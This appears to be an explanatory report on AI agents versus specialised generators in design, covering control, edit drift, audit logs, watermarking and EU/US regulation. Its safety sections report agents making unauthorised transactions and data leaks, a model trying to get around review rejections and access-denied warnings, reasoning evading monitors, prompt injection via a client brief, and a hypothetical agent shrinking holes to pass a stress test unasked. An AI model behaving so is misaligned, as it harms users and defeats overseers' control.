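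In *3DCodeFactory*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on an agent's whole working process instead of its finished programs. The agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running in Claude Code, built 3D objects and scenes and checked its own renders as it worked. An AI judge scored 13,312 of these runs, and the researchers kept 5,045. Training on those runs raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on BlenderWorld from 53.0 to 70.1, above the 60.6 of Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the same family with 2.4 trillion parameters. Training on unfiltered runs raised it only to 63.9, so filtering accounted for about a third of the gain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself scored 76.1.

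The trained Qwen model still works as an agent, so it is slower than a generator. It also wrote about three times as many tokens per task as it did before training, which offsets some of the saving from its small size. Image models trained on EditAgent's pictures kept their speed. Generators can also help agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an image generator to draw the reference pictures for the agent's tasks.

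Such training pays off only if the job comes up often enough. If the data and training cost F, and the specialised model saves d on each part, the investment breaks even after F/d parts. Assuming F is $100,000 and d is the $2.98 difference from the cost example, which ignores repairs, break-even takes about 33,600 parts. A large parts supplier might make that many, but a workshop that designs a few brackets a year never would. If the agent's price halves, the break-even point rises to about 72,000 parts.

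## What a user can steer and correct

The cost example assumed that a designer could repair either system's result to the same standard. In practice, a repair can range from changing one number to starting again. Agents usually leave files that are easier to correct than a generative model's output, although some of those files break when someone edits them. Agents also act on a computer, often with access to the user's files and accounts, so the user has to control their actions as well as their output.

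### Three tests of control

Researchers can test a user's control over a result in three ways. The *match* test checks whether the result meets the specification, such as a plate with two 6 mm holes. In the *isolation* test, researchers change one part and check whether the rest stays the same. Widening the holes, for example, shouldn't make the plate thicker. In the *takeover* test, a person stops the system midway, or takes its finished file, and tries to continue by hand.

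Testing whether a design matches its specification can only catch errors that the specification covers. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, gave GPT-6 Astra 12 written requests for parts and assemblies. All 12 results met every listed requirement, and 11 passed the checks for valid solids. Typical errors nevertheless included drive components that couldn't transmit motion and gaps between parts that should join. An engineer would take it for granted that a design should avoid these errors, but the listed requirements didn't cover them.

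An agent can ask about details the request leaves out, whereas a single-shot generator has to fill them in itself. According to OpenAI, Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and waits before consequential decisions. Users can also send new instructions while it works. Earlier models sometimes treated these as a new goal and forgot the original request.

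Steering also depends on speed. Astra took between 23 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes on each of the 12 requests, so a designer who wants to compare five versions may wait most of a day. A generator that produces a result in a minute gives less exact control over each one but allows many more attempts.

### Editable files that break

The user can change a dimension, a layer or a track directly in an editable source, but the rest of the file has to update correctly. Suppose the bracket is 100 mm long and has a hole centred 10 mm from its right-hand end. The program can store the hole's position as "length − 10" or as 90, and both versions produce the same part. If the user then shortens the bracket to 90 mm, the formula moves the hole to 80, but the fixed number leaves it centred on the edge, where it becomes a half-circle notch.

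*CRAFT* (2026) measures how often generated CAD programs keep such formulas. Programs from its team of agents averaged 13.1 adjustable parameters, and 66.8% of their secondary values were formulas instead of fixed numbers. The figures were 4.2 and 47.7% for GPT-5.2, and 0.1 and 3.0% for the much older GPT-4o.

Zou and colleagues partly tested whether a person can take over a file that Astra has made. They gave Astra 11 finished solids without their construction history, and it rebuilt each one as a SOLIDWORKS file with sketches, features and dimensions. Five of the files contained invalid solids. In each of the other six, the researchers changed ten dimensions by hand, one at a time. Of these 60 changes, 52 worked, and the eight failures all came from two files. In one failure, making a housing deeper added material that closed its existing holes.

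Astra also approximated smooth curved surfaces with stacks of flat-sided slices. Someone can edit each slice, but no single dimension changes the curve.

General-purpose models have similar trouble editing existing parts. *CADEngBench* tested eight of them on editing supplied CAD files, with one attempt per edit. They succeeded in 247 of 248 edits to files with a single independent body, but in only 40 to 46% of edits to files whose history involved joins, cuts or several bodies. *ReliCAD* (2026) explains that a small error in one feature can make later features fail.

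A parameter can also have the wrong effect. In one generated part from CADEngBench, the setting for a flange's radius also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part worked at its original size, but at the smallest radius its calculated stress was about three times that of the reference part. The AI models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

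Even a well-built file may be unreadable to the person who needs it. CADMAGEDDON scatters its dimensions through the code as plain numbers, and a 1,000-line Blender script is of little use to an artist who doesn't program. Some specialised generators do produce convenient controls. *Pointer-CAD v2* (2026) describes one that plans a part's dimensions in writing before building the part. In one example, editing the plan changes the part's inner and outer radii, and the whole sequence doesn't have to be generated again.

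### Controls for specialised generators

Users of image generators have several controls besides the written request. A mask, like the one in the living-room example, determines where the generator works but not what it puts there. *SteerFlow* (2026) uses SAM3 to outline the object automatically.

A *reference image* shows the generator an object, person or style to follow. A *depth map* is a greyscale image in which brightness indicates distance, so a generator that accepts one can refurnish a room while keeping its layout. A stick figure can similarly set a person's pose. In 3D, ADSL's rough models set an object's proportions for TRELLIS. Such guides are good for composition but too imprecise to set a hole to 6 mm.

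Many diffusion models also let the user choose how strongly to apply the request. The model makes one prediction with the instruction, c, and one without it, u, then combines them:

prediction used = u + s(c − u)

At s = 1, the model uses the prediction it makes with the instruction. A higher s exaggerates the instruction's effect, which can make the picture follow the request more closely but look less natural.

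A *seed* is a number that determines the random noise an image model starts from. The same model, request, settings and seed normally give the same picture. A user can therefore keep the seed, change one word of the request and see the effect of that word, although it may alter the whole picture.

Even with these controls, some professionals want conventional ones. An Adobe product director told TechRadar that many users want "knobs and controls", partly because fine adjustments are hard to describe in words.

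### Drift over repeated edits

Image generators can drift over repeated edits, as the 3D generators in EditHero did. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), one version of an image model kept following requests over ten edits, but the chef in the image gradually came to look like a different person.

*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) measured drift on 252 real photographs. Each went through ten local edits, such as adding an object or changing its colour, and an AI judge scored the final picture from 1 to 5. The researchers tested FLUX.2-klein, the image model EditAgent also used, and two versions of it they had trained to edit their own earlier output.

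| Version | Rest preserved | Picture quality | Requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 3.03 | 2.73 | 3.31 |
| Trained on its own edits | 3.85 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| Trained on its own edits, and also shown the original photograph | 4.08 | 3.46 | 2.80 |

The training took about 4.4 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip and greatly reduced the drift. The drift had occurred even though the researchers used the same seed throughout each sequence.

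Showing the model the original photograph preserved even more, but it also undid some of the user's earlier edits. In one sequence, a stool that the user had turned yellow was blue again three edits later. A layered Photoshop file avoids this conflict because it stores the original and each edit separately.

General-purpose models can drift too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with edits that can be exactly reversed. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger.

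After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, three leading models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) preserved about 75% of the content on average. In a smaller test with pictures, the best image editors scored 28 to 30%. The two tests measured similarity differently, so the size of the gap is approximate.

In the main test, the language models wrote out each edited file in one pass rather than working as agents, so they could damage any part of it, much as an image model can when it redraws a whole photograph. Four GPT models scored about six points lower when given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, partly because they still often rewrote files instead of using code to make targeted changes. Text files are therefore safer to edit than pictures only if the system leaves the rest of the file alone, as the agents in EditHero mostly did.

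About 80% of the loss came from single round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points. A user who compares versions after each edit could catch many of these failures before building on them. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved without loss.

### What professionals want to control

Professionals seem to want different amounts of help at different stages. According to *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026), designers like to alternate between open exploration and focused work. Once they know what they want, they prefer an AI system that follows their plan, and they can find one that takes the initiative "stubborn". Participants in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025) also wanted designers to keep authority over creative decisions.

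Programmers have more experience with agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines a survey with observations of 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience, and concludes that professional developers control the agents they use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides that control into four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Even so, the developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked, partly because they relied more on individual prompts than on standing instructions.

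Control also doesn't guarantee a sense of ownership. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), two creative professionals rated their control over an AI system at 3.42, close to the 3.80 from five AI professionals. But they rated their ownership at only 2.75, compared with 3.78 from the AI professionals. One of the creative professionals missed being able to supply personal images. The study had only seven participants, so its result is a hypothesis to test. None of these studies compared the same professionals using both an agent and a specialised generator.

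### Agents with access to files and accounts

A poor image generator can waste the user's time, but an agent that can use a browser, email and local files might also send a private drawing to the wrong person, delete a project or buy something without permission.

OpenAI tested this risk with computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, according to OpenAI's launch post for Astra. *Automatic review* uses a second model to assess risky actions before they happen.

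| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Automatic review prevented about four fifths of Sol's unintended outcomes and a quarter of Astra's. Sol with review still did worse than Astra without it. The figures aren't estimates of everyday risk, because the tasks were unusually difficult. OpenAI also notes that the models ran in a simple research harness without the confirmation steps that Codex users get.

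OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. The agents used realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files that were easy to confuse, but each task had a safe solution. The table shows how often things went wrong with and without a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions for when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

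| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy worked best against unauthorised purchases and other transactions, where an agent can easily recognise that it should ask. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent may not realise that outsiders can see a shared folder, in which case it has no reason to ask.

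### Permissions, approvals and undo

A *sandbox* limits what an agent can do, such as which files it can change and whether its commands can use the network. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the agent can work freely inside the sandbox, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask before going further. *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI requires a sandbox when its own staff use Codex, allows network access only to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

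A user who has to confirm hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading the requests. Automatic review can handle many of these requests instead. According to OpenAI, it should block actions such as sending passwords to an untrusted site, weakening security settings or causing irreversible damage. It doesn't cover routine actions inside the sandbox, and the user still has to approve each application before the agent can operate it on screen.

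These protections work only if the agent respects them. In one test, OpenAI had automatic review reject an action. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by trying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, where the software itself gave a warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

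Because the Codex sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools, an agent confined to one folder might still change files outside it through a connector to a design program.

A user's last protection against an agent's mistakes is being able to undo them. OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit folders under version control, which stores earlier versions of files, and starting with read-only access to other folders. A designer can get similar protection by giving the agent a copy of the project. Neither method can recall an email or reverse a payment, so those actions need approval beforehand.

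### Prompt injection

An agent may also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. For example, a client's brief might contain a hidden instruction to send the project files to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the brief as text, and may not distinguish between them.

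The security company Gray Swan tested 1,810 such attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated computers. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085

which gives a p of about 0.6% for Astra. In reality, some situations are much easier to attack than others, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate per attempt isn't enough when an attacker can keep trying.

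The danger is greatest when an agent can read untrusted text, see private files and send data out. The workflow that Adobe plans for its local connectors, from a client's brief in Google Docs to a message in Slack, could combine all three. Removing any one makes data theft much harder. For example, an agent with no network access can still edit the photograph if the user reads the brief and then pastes it into the request.

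### Control over the product and the process

An agent can give the user excellent control over the product but little control over its own actions along the way. For example, it might deliver a bracket with correct holes and a tidy feature tree after emailing the drawing to the wrong supplier. It would still get full marks on the match, isolation and takeover tests, because they cover only the bracket.

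A specialised text-to-3D model running on the designer's computer without network access can't contact a supplier, but its mesh may have holes of the wrong size and no dimension the designer can edit to fix them. A sandboxed agent working on a copy of the project can produce an editable file while the sandbox tightly limits its actions. The designer then has to check the file and send it to the supplier personally.

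## What records each route leaves behind

If the designer misses a mistake in the bracket and the supplier makes a thousand copies that don't fit the bolts, someone from outside the project may have to find out what went wrong. *Auditability* is an outsider's ability to establish what a system made, by which steps, from which inputs and on whose instruction. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that authorised people must be able to verify the record both during the work and afterwards. An agent can leave far more to examine than a specialised generator, provided that someone saves the records.

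### What remains after a run

| | Specialised generator | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt | Request, later messages and approvals |
| Inputs | Reference pictures, masks | Files, web pages and emails that the agent opened |
| System | Model version, seed, settings | Versions of the model, harness and applications |
| Steps | None that a person can easily interpret | Commands, scripts, clicks and tool results |
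| Intermediate results | Partly denoised data, normally discarded | Earlier versions of the file, renders, test results |
| Result | Mesh, pixels or waveform | The same, often with an editable source |

A generative model can leave a complete record that is very short. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives sample settings for an image model: a ten-digit seed, an instruction strength of 7.5, 50 steps, and the name of the scheduling method. These settings are normally enough to reproduce the picture when combined with the prompt, any reference pictures and the same model.

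An agent's record is longer and easier to leave incomplete. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) also calls for human approvals in the same chain of records. The sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) logs only the time, the session and the name of each action before it happens, although the paper's wider design includes logging the parameters. For the bracket, an entry from the sample code would show that the agent cut a hole, but not how wide.

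### Tracing a hole of the wrong size

Suppose the customer asked for 6 mm holes and received 5.7 mm ones.

If a generator made the part, the investigator can read the prompt and confirm that it specified 6 mm. Converting the circle to a 24-sided polygon when the shape was turned into triangles would explain only about 0.05 mm of the missing 0.3 mm, so most of the error must have come from the model. Running the model with 20 other seeds would show whether its holes are always too small or merely vary. But the investigator can't identify the step that went wrong, because no denoising step sets a diameter.

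If an agent made the part, the investigator can open the CadQuery program and check the hole diameter. If it is 6, the fault arose later, perhaps in manufacturing. If it is 5.7, the investigator can search the log for the first command with that number. Suppose it appears in the 31st tool call, straight after a simulation showed too much stress around the holes. The agent apparently shrank the holes to pass the strength test without asking the customer. Next time, the designer can tell the agent that the hole size is fixed.

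Even without a log, an investigator can use saved versions to find when an error appeared. To find when a hole first went wrong, the investigator measures it in the middle version, then repeats the search in the half that contains the first bad version. For n versions, this takes at most about log₂ n measurements, or eight for 200 versions, as long as the hole stayed wrong once the error appeared.

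A log can also reveal a shortcut. In the Remote Labor Index's bathroom project, anyone with a complete list of tool calls could have seen, without opening the 3D file, that GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make its picture.

### Replaying an agent's work

Anyone with the right version of CadQuery can rerun the bracket's program, get the same solid and measure it, without using an AI model. This is the best reason to think agents are easier to audit. Asking the agent to repeat the whole job is much less informative, because the model may take different steps and its provider may have changed it since.

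Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested the open-source recorder of that name, which saves a model's answers during a job. In a replay, the agent's program repeats its steps using the saved answers instead of calling the model. No replay contacted a live model in any of the ten test scenarios. However, only two of ten jobs that used tools ran to the end, because NovaFabric didn't also play back the tools' responses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October report, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes a newer version that can play back many of these responses, but nobody has yet repeated the test with it.

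The recorder captured every expected model call and MCP tool call. But its records were only about 65% complete measured against all the evidence each scenario should have produced, because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

An auditor also needs to know that nobody altered the log afterwards. A common safeguard uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Each log entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

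hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes 5.7 to 6 in entry 31, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. The forger could recalculate them all, so an independent party should hold a copy of the last fingerprint or add a signed timestamp to it. NovaFabric combines a related structure with signatures and timestamps, and it detected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. It can't detect a false record signed by the key holder.

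Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 logging tools in June 2026 and found none that could prove a stored log was unaltered or reconstruct a recorded run from it. He develops NovaFabric, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The tools have largely adopted the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard that gives events such as model calls common names. These names make logs easier to compare but don't prevent them from being altered.

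It can also be hard to establish who gave an instruction. An agent that works through the designer's account may appear in an application's own log as the designer. If it passes part of the job to another agent, the record has to connect the two agents. *Auditable Agents*, one of the systems in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's survey, signs its records and chains them with hashes, but reports that it only partly traces such delegation. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' logs consistent.

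### Why a long log may not help

Reviewing a job with 400 tool calls at 15 seconds per call would take an hour and 40 minutes, perhaps longer than the agent took to do the job. So reviewers will search the log or read only parts of it. Searching works well when a reviewer already suspects a particular number, such as 5.7, but not for a mistake that nobody suspects.

Screen control leaves a poorer record than commands do. A reader can understand "Cut a hole, diameter 6" on its own, but needs a screenshot to interpret a click 812 pixels from the left, and the same click might hit a different button in a larger window. Scripts can also fail in newer versions of an application, as the Blender 5.0 crashes in 3DCodeBench showed, so an auditor may need an old copy to repeat the work.

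The model's written reasoning may not show why the agent shrank the holes. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. An auditor can use the reasoning as a lead, but the commands are better evidence because they show that the diameter changed straight after the stress test, whatever explanation the agent wrote.

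In programming and CAD, an agent's work is easier to audit than a generator's if someone keeps the commands and the source. It may be harder to audit if the agent worked by clicking, saved no earlier versions and delivered only a mesh, because the agent had more chances to make a mistake and left no good record of its steps.

### Signed records attached to a file

Someone who comes across a picture online has no access to these logs and has to rely on what the file contains. *Content Credentials* are signed records of a file's origin and history, based on an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They work as follows:

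1. The program that makes or edits the file writes statements about the tool, the action and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and includes it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a digital certificate. According to C2PA, a product has to pass a security evaluation before an approved authority will issue one.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

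A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the record still belongs to this file. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful.

Under C2PA's guidance, the record can label a file as made entirely by an AI model, modified with one, or edited by a person. It can also mark the part that changed. In one example, a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle shows where AI removed a tree, and the same could be done for the living-room lamp. The record can include the prompt, the seed and the other settings, so the image file could contain almost everything that remains after a generator has run.

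A sample check in OpenAI's *Content provenance* returns the issuer, the model and the time of generation. OpenAI leaves out the user, the organisation and the prompt, which protects privacy because prompts can contain personal information, but also means an outsider can't tell who gave the instruction.

### Watermarks inside the output

Content Credentials are easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Google DeepMind's SynthID is one such system for images and audio. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) that it would add SynthID to its generated images alongside Content Credentials, and it extended SynthID to audio in July. The watermark can survive a screenshot or light editing, but heavy cropping or compression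 may destroy it. It also carries less information than a signed record.

For text, OpenAI has its own method, textGrain, which it uses for ChatGPT in the EU. Before the model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a probability. The system makes n altered sets of these probabilities that average out to the original set p:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = p

A secret key determines which set the model uses. A detector with the same key checks whether the favoured choices appear more often than chance would explain. The standard version detected 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. OpenAI notes that code is harder to mark than prose because it offers fewer plausible choices at each step. This limits the method's use for agents, which do much of their work by writing code.

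### Agent work that carries no mark

In Willison's pelican scene, Blender calculated the pixels from Astra's script, so there was no image generator to add a watermark. A watermark in the script's wording wouldn't have reached the picture either. Willison published the session transcript, but the picture itself contains no sign of it. Similarly, an agent can change a whole music mix by adjusting the volume and equaliser of recorded tracks, without using a sound generator that could add a watermark.

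OpenAI watermarks pictures that its image generator makes in Codex but not Blender's renders, so two pictures from the same Codex session can carry different marks. In the bathroom project, such a system would mark the picture that wasn't rendered from the 3D model and leave an actual render of the model unmarked.

Adobe makes a similar distinction. According to its *Generative AI content transparency*, it began attaching C2PA records automatically in August 2026, in response to new transparency laws, and users can't turn them off. This applies only to generative AI tools, not to "traditional AI-powered features". By that rule, generating the wall behind the lamp in the living-room photograph would trigger a record, but warming the light with a slider would not, even if an agent chose the setting. Adobe's connectors already work in Claude, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so agents can make both kinds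 of edit.

A photograph can also carry the mark after all its generated pixels are gone. In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on all exports regardless of AI usage* (2026), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a community expert explains that the mark stays even if the user later deletes the part that AI generated. An agent's adjustments may leave no mark, even if they affect the whole image.

Blender has no built-in connection to language models, but its developers offer an MCP server that runs the model's code "without any guards" to protect the user's data. The server's official page describes neither an activity log nor a mark showing that AI was used. The code could reach a log on the same computer, so one kept elsewhere would be safer for an audit. Blender can write details such as the date, frame number, camera and computer name into a render, according to *Metadata*, a page from an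 older manual, but none of these identifies an agent.

The application or the harness could close the gap by adding a record itself. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) presents a free add-on for ComfyUI, a program for running image generators. The add-on attaches a signed record of the models, settings and author to each picture. Other software already signs files that no media generator made. Adobe's *Take Control of Your Video Attribution with Content Credentials at Export* (2026) describes an option to attach the creator's details to any exported video, and OpenAI adds C2PA records to PDFs from its supported tools. A harness for Blender could attach a signed record to each render, with the name of the model and the hashes of the script and the scene file.

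It would still have to choose a label. C2PA's guidance includes no example of an agent operating ordinary software, and its categories don't fit the pelican well, because no person drew it and no image model generated its pixels.

Such signing would also be voluntary. Someone who wants to pass off an agent's render as a photograph can use a harness that adds no mark, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is free of AI. The World Privacy Forum points out that the absence of C2PA data can also reduce trust in a file, so people could distrust a scene that an artist modelled by hand in Blender.

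## Where regulation could apply

Harness makers can choose whether to sign an agent's renders unless a law requires it. Lawmakers can also act much earlier in the process. In the bracket example, one company trained the general-purpose model, another may have trained a specialised generator, and a third supplies the CAD program and its connector. A machine builder uses these products, and a workshop or 3D printer makes the part. Rules or proposals exist for each of these stages.

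| Point | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | EU duties for model developers | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Specialised model | US reporting threshold for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Expert tool or connector | US export licences for some chip-design software | Introduced in 2022 |
| Firm or person using AI | EU labels for deep fakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
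| Output or physical step | EU marking of AI content | Applies to older systems too since 2 December 2026 |
| Output or physical step | Blocking of gun parts in 3D printers (California, New York) | Signed in 2026, sales rules from 2029 at the earliest |
| Output or physical step | Screening of DNA orders | US rule under revision since 2025, EU law proposed |

### Rules for general-purpose models

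The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply a general-purpose model in the EU. The Act defines such a model partly by whether it can competently do a wide range of tasks. This is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and if it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video.

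A common estimate of a language model's training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With one billion parameters, a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The leading general-purpose models are far above that.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August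 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first 26 signatories (Euronews, 2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but it must still comply with the Act. The Commission has tried to spare smaller companies. Someone who adapts an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation.

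California and New York have set a much higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, has similar aims but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic supported SB 53. Opponents feared that companies would face a different law in every state, although these two are fairly similar.

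Any computing threshold is a rough measure of what a model can do. The Commission admits this in its guidelines, but argues that developers can estimate the amount of computing fairly easily. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the largest AI companies instead of individual models, based on features such as research spending. That would cover risky conduct between model releases, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous specialised model.

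### Rules for specialised models

Most specialised generators fall outside the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission gives examples of models that are too narrow to count as general-purpose even when trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. They include models for generating songs from lyrics, making sound effects, sharpening pictures, filling in damaged parts of pictures and modelling the weather. On that reading, the duties do not apply to a music generator like Suno or a weather model like GraphCast, but they do apply to a large text-to-image model, because the Commission considers pictures flexible enough to serve many purposes.

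Mesh generators and protein-structure models don't produce language, pictures or video, so they fail the simple test however much computation their training used. The Commission could still decide that one of them is general enough to count as a general-purpose model. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

The CAD generator Arko-T, an adapted model with 4 billion parameters, shows how the rule on adaptations works. Assuming 2,000 tokens for each of its roughly 1.3 million training examples, one pass through the data takes

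6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of 10²³. Even with several passes over the data, the extra training would use far less than a third of the computation used to train any model that meets the threshold. Arko-T's developers would therefore not take on the duties of a general-purpose model developer.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a stricter threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The administration was concerned that a fairly small model could help someone design a dangerous organism. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

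The lower threshold would have covered ESM3, the large protein model, which took about 10²⁴ operations to train. It would have missed the sequence model ProteinMPNN, which has fewer than two million parameters. A size limit can therefore miss a small model that is essential to a design process. Lawmakers could regulate specific abilities instead, such as designing toxins, but they would have to keep a list of these abilities up to date and decide how to test for each one. Such rules would also burden many laboratories that use the same tools to develop medicines.

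### Rules for expert tools and connectors

Governments sometimes control expert software directly. In August 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring export licences for software used to design the most advanced type of transistor. The department wanted to protect a technology with military uses. Critics of such controls warn that they cost American companies sales and encourage other countries to develop replacements. The department answers that few companies make this software, so a control can at least delay a rival. That reasoning doesn't apply to Blender or FreeCAD, which anyone can download and modify.

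An application can't easily detect whether a script came from an agent or a person. A connector or harness can, because it handles the model's calls. A law could therefore require connectors and harnesses to keep logs, which the Singapore Consensus only recommends. Logs would help investigators trace problems such as the bracket's 5.7 mm holes, but detailed logs can expose private files. Lawmakers could limit how long companies keep the logs and who may read them.

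A logging rule would be hard to enforce against everyone, because volunteers have built connectors before and someone who wants to avoid logging could write another. It would work better for companies that sell agents to businesses than for individuals who assemble their own.

The AI Act already applies to companies that supply agents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that may deal with people must identify itself as AI and name the person it acts for. For example, if the machine builder's agent emails a supplier about the bracket, it should tell the supplier both facts. The agent's commands to the CAD program don't need this notice, because no person receives them.

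### Rules for the firm or person using AI

The same guidelines explain the duties of *deployers*, the firms and people who use an AI system professionally. Deployers must visibly label a *deep fake*, which is AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video content that resembles real things and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "real" broadly, so a convincing picture of a person who doesn't exist can count. A picture of an elephant driving a car doesn't count, and Willison's pelican on a bicycle presumably doesn't either.

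The duty falls on the firm, so a designer who works there isn't a separate deployer. A company that only orders an advertisement from an agency isn't a deployer either, if it has no say in how the agency uses AI. Private individuals are exempt when they use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post the deep fake on social media, so the duty doesn't apply to many of the people who might mislead others.

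The Act lets artists and film-makers disclose deep fakes less intrusively in works that are clearly artistic, satirical or fictional, since they could object that a prominent label spoils their work. The label mustn't stop the audience from enjoying the work, but they can't leave it out.

One advantage of regulating users is that a firm knows what it will do with a picture, whereas the model's developer doesn't. The same realistic armchair might appear in a film set or in an advertisement that misleads customers. But a regulator has to supervise thousands of firms instead of a few developers, and a dishonest firm can omit the label.

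### Rules for digital outputs

Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark AI-made pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure.

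This rule covers many specialised generators that are not subject to the duties for general-purpose models. Paul, Weiss points out that even a single-purpose voice cloner may have to mark its output. A music generator may therefore be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model but still have to mark every song.

The exceptions depend on how much an edit changes. In the living-room photograph, a minor colour correction needs no mark, but removing the lamp needs one if it changes the picture's meaning. An agent that only adjusts the equaliser on a recorded song can usually leave the song unmarked. Source code, including comments, is exempt, so the rule doesn't affect most work by coding agents.

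The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling in June 2026. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two parts (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs signed the part on marking. Adobe and Suno weren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and may have to explain their methods in more detail.

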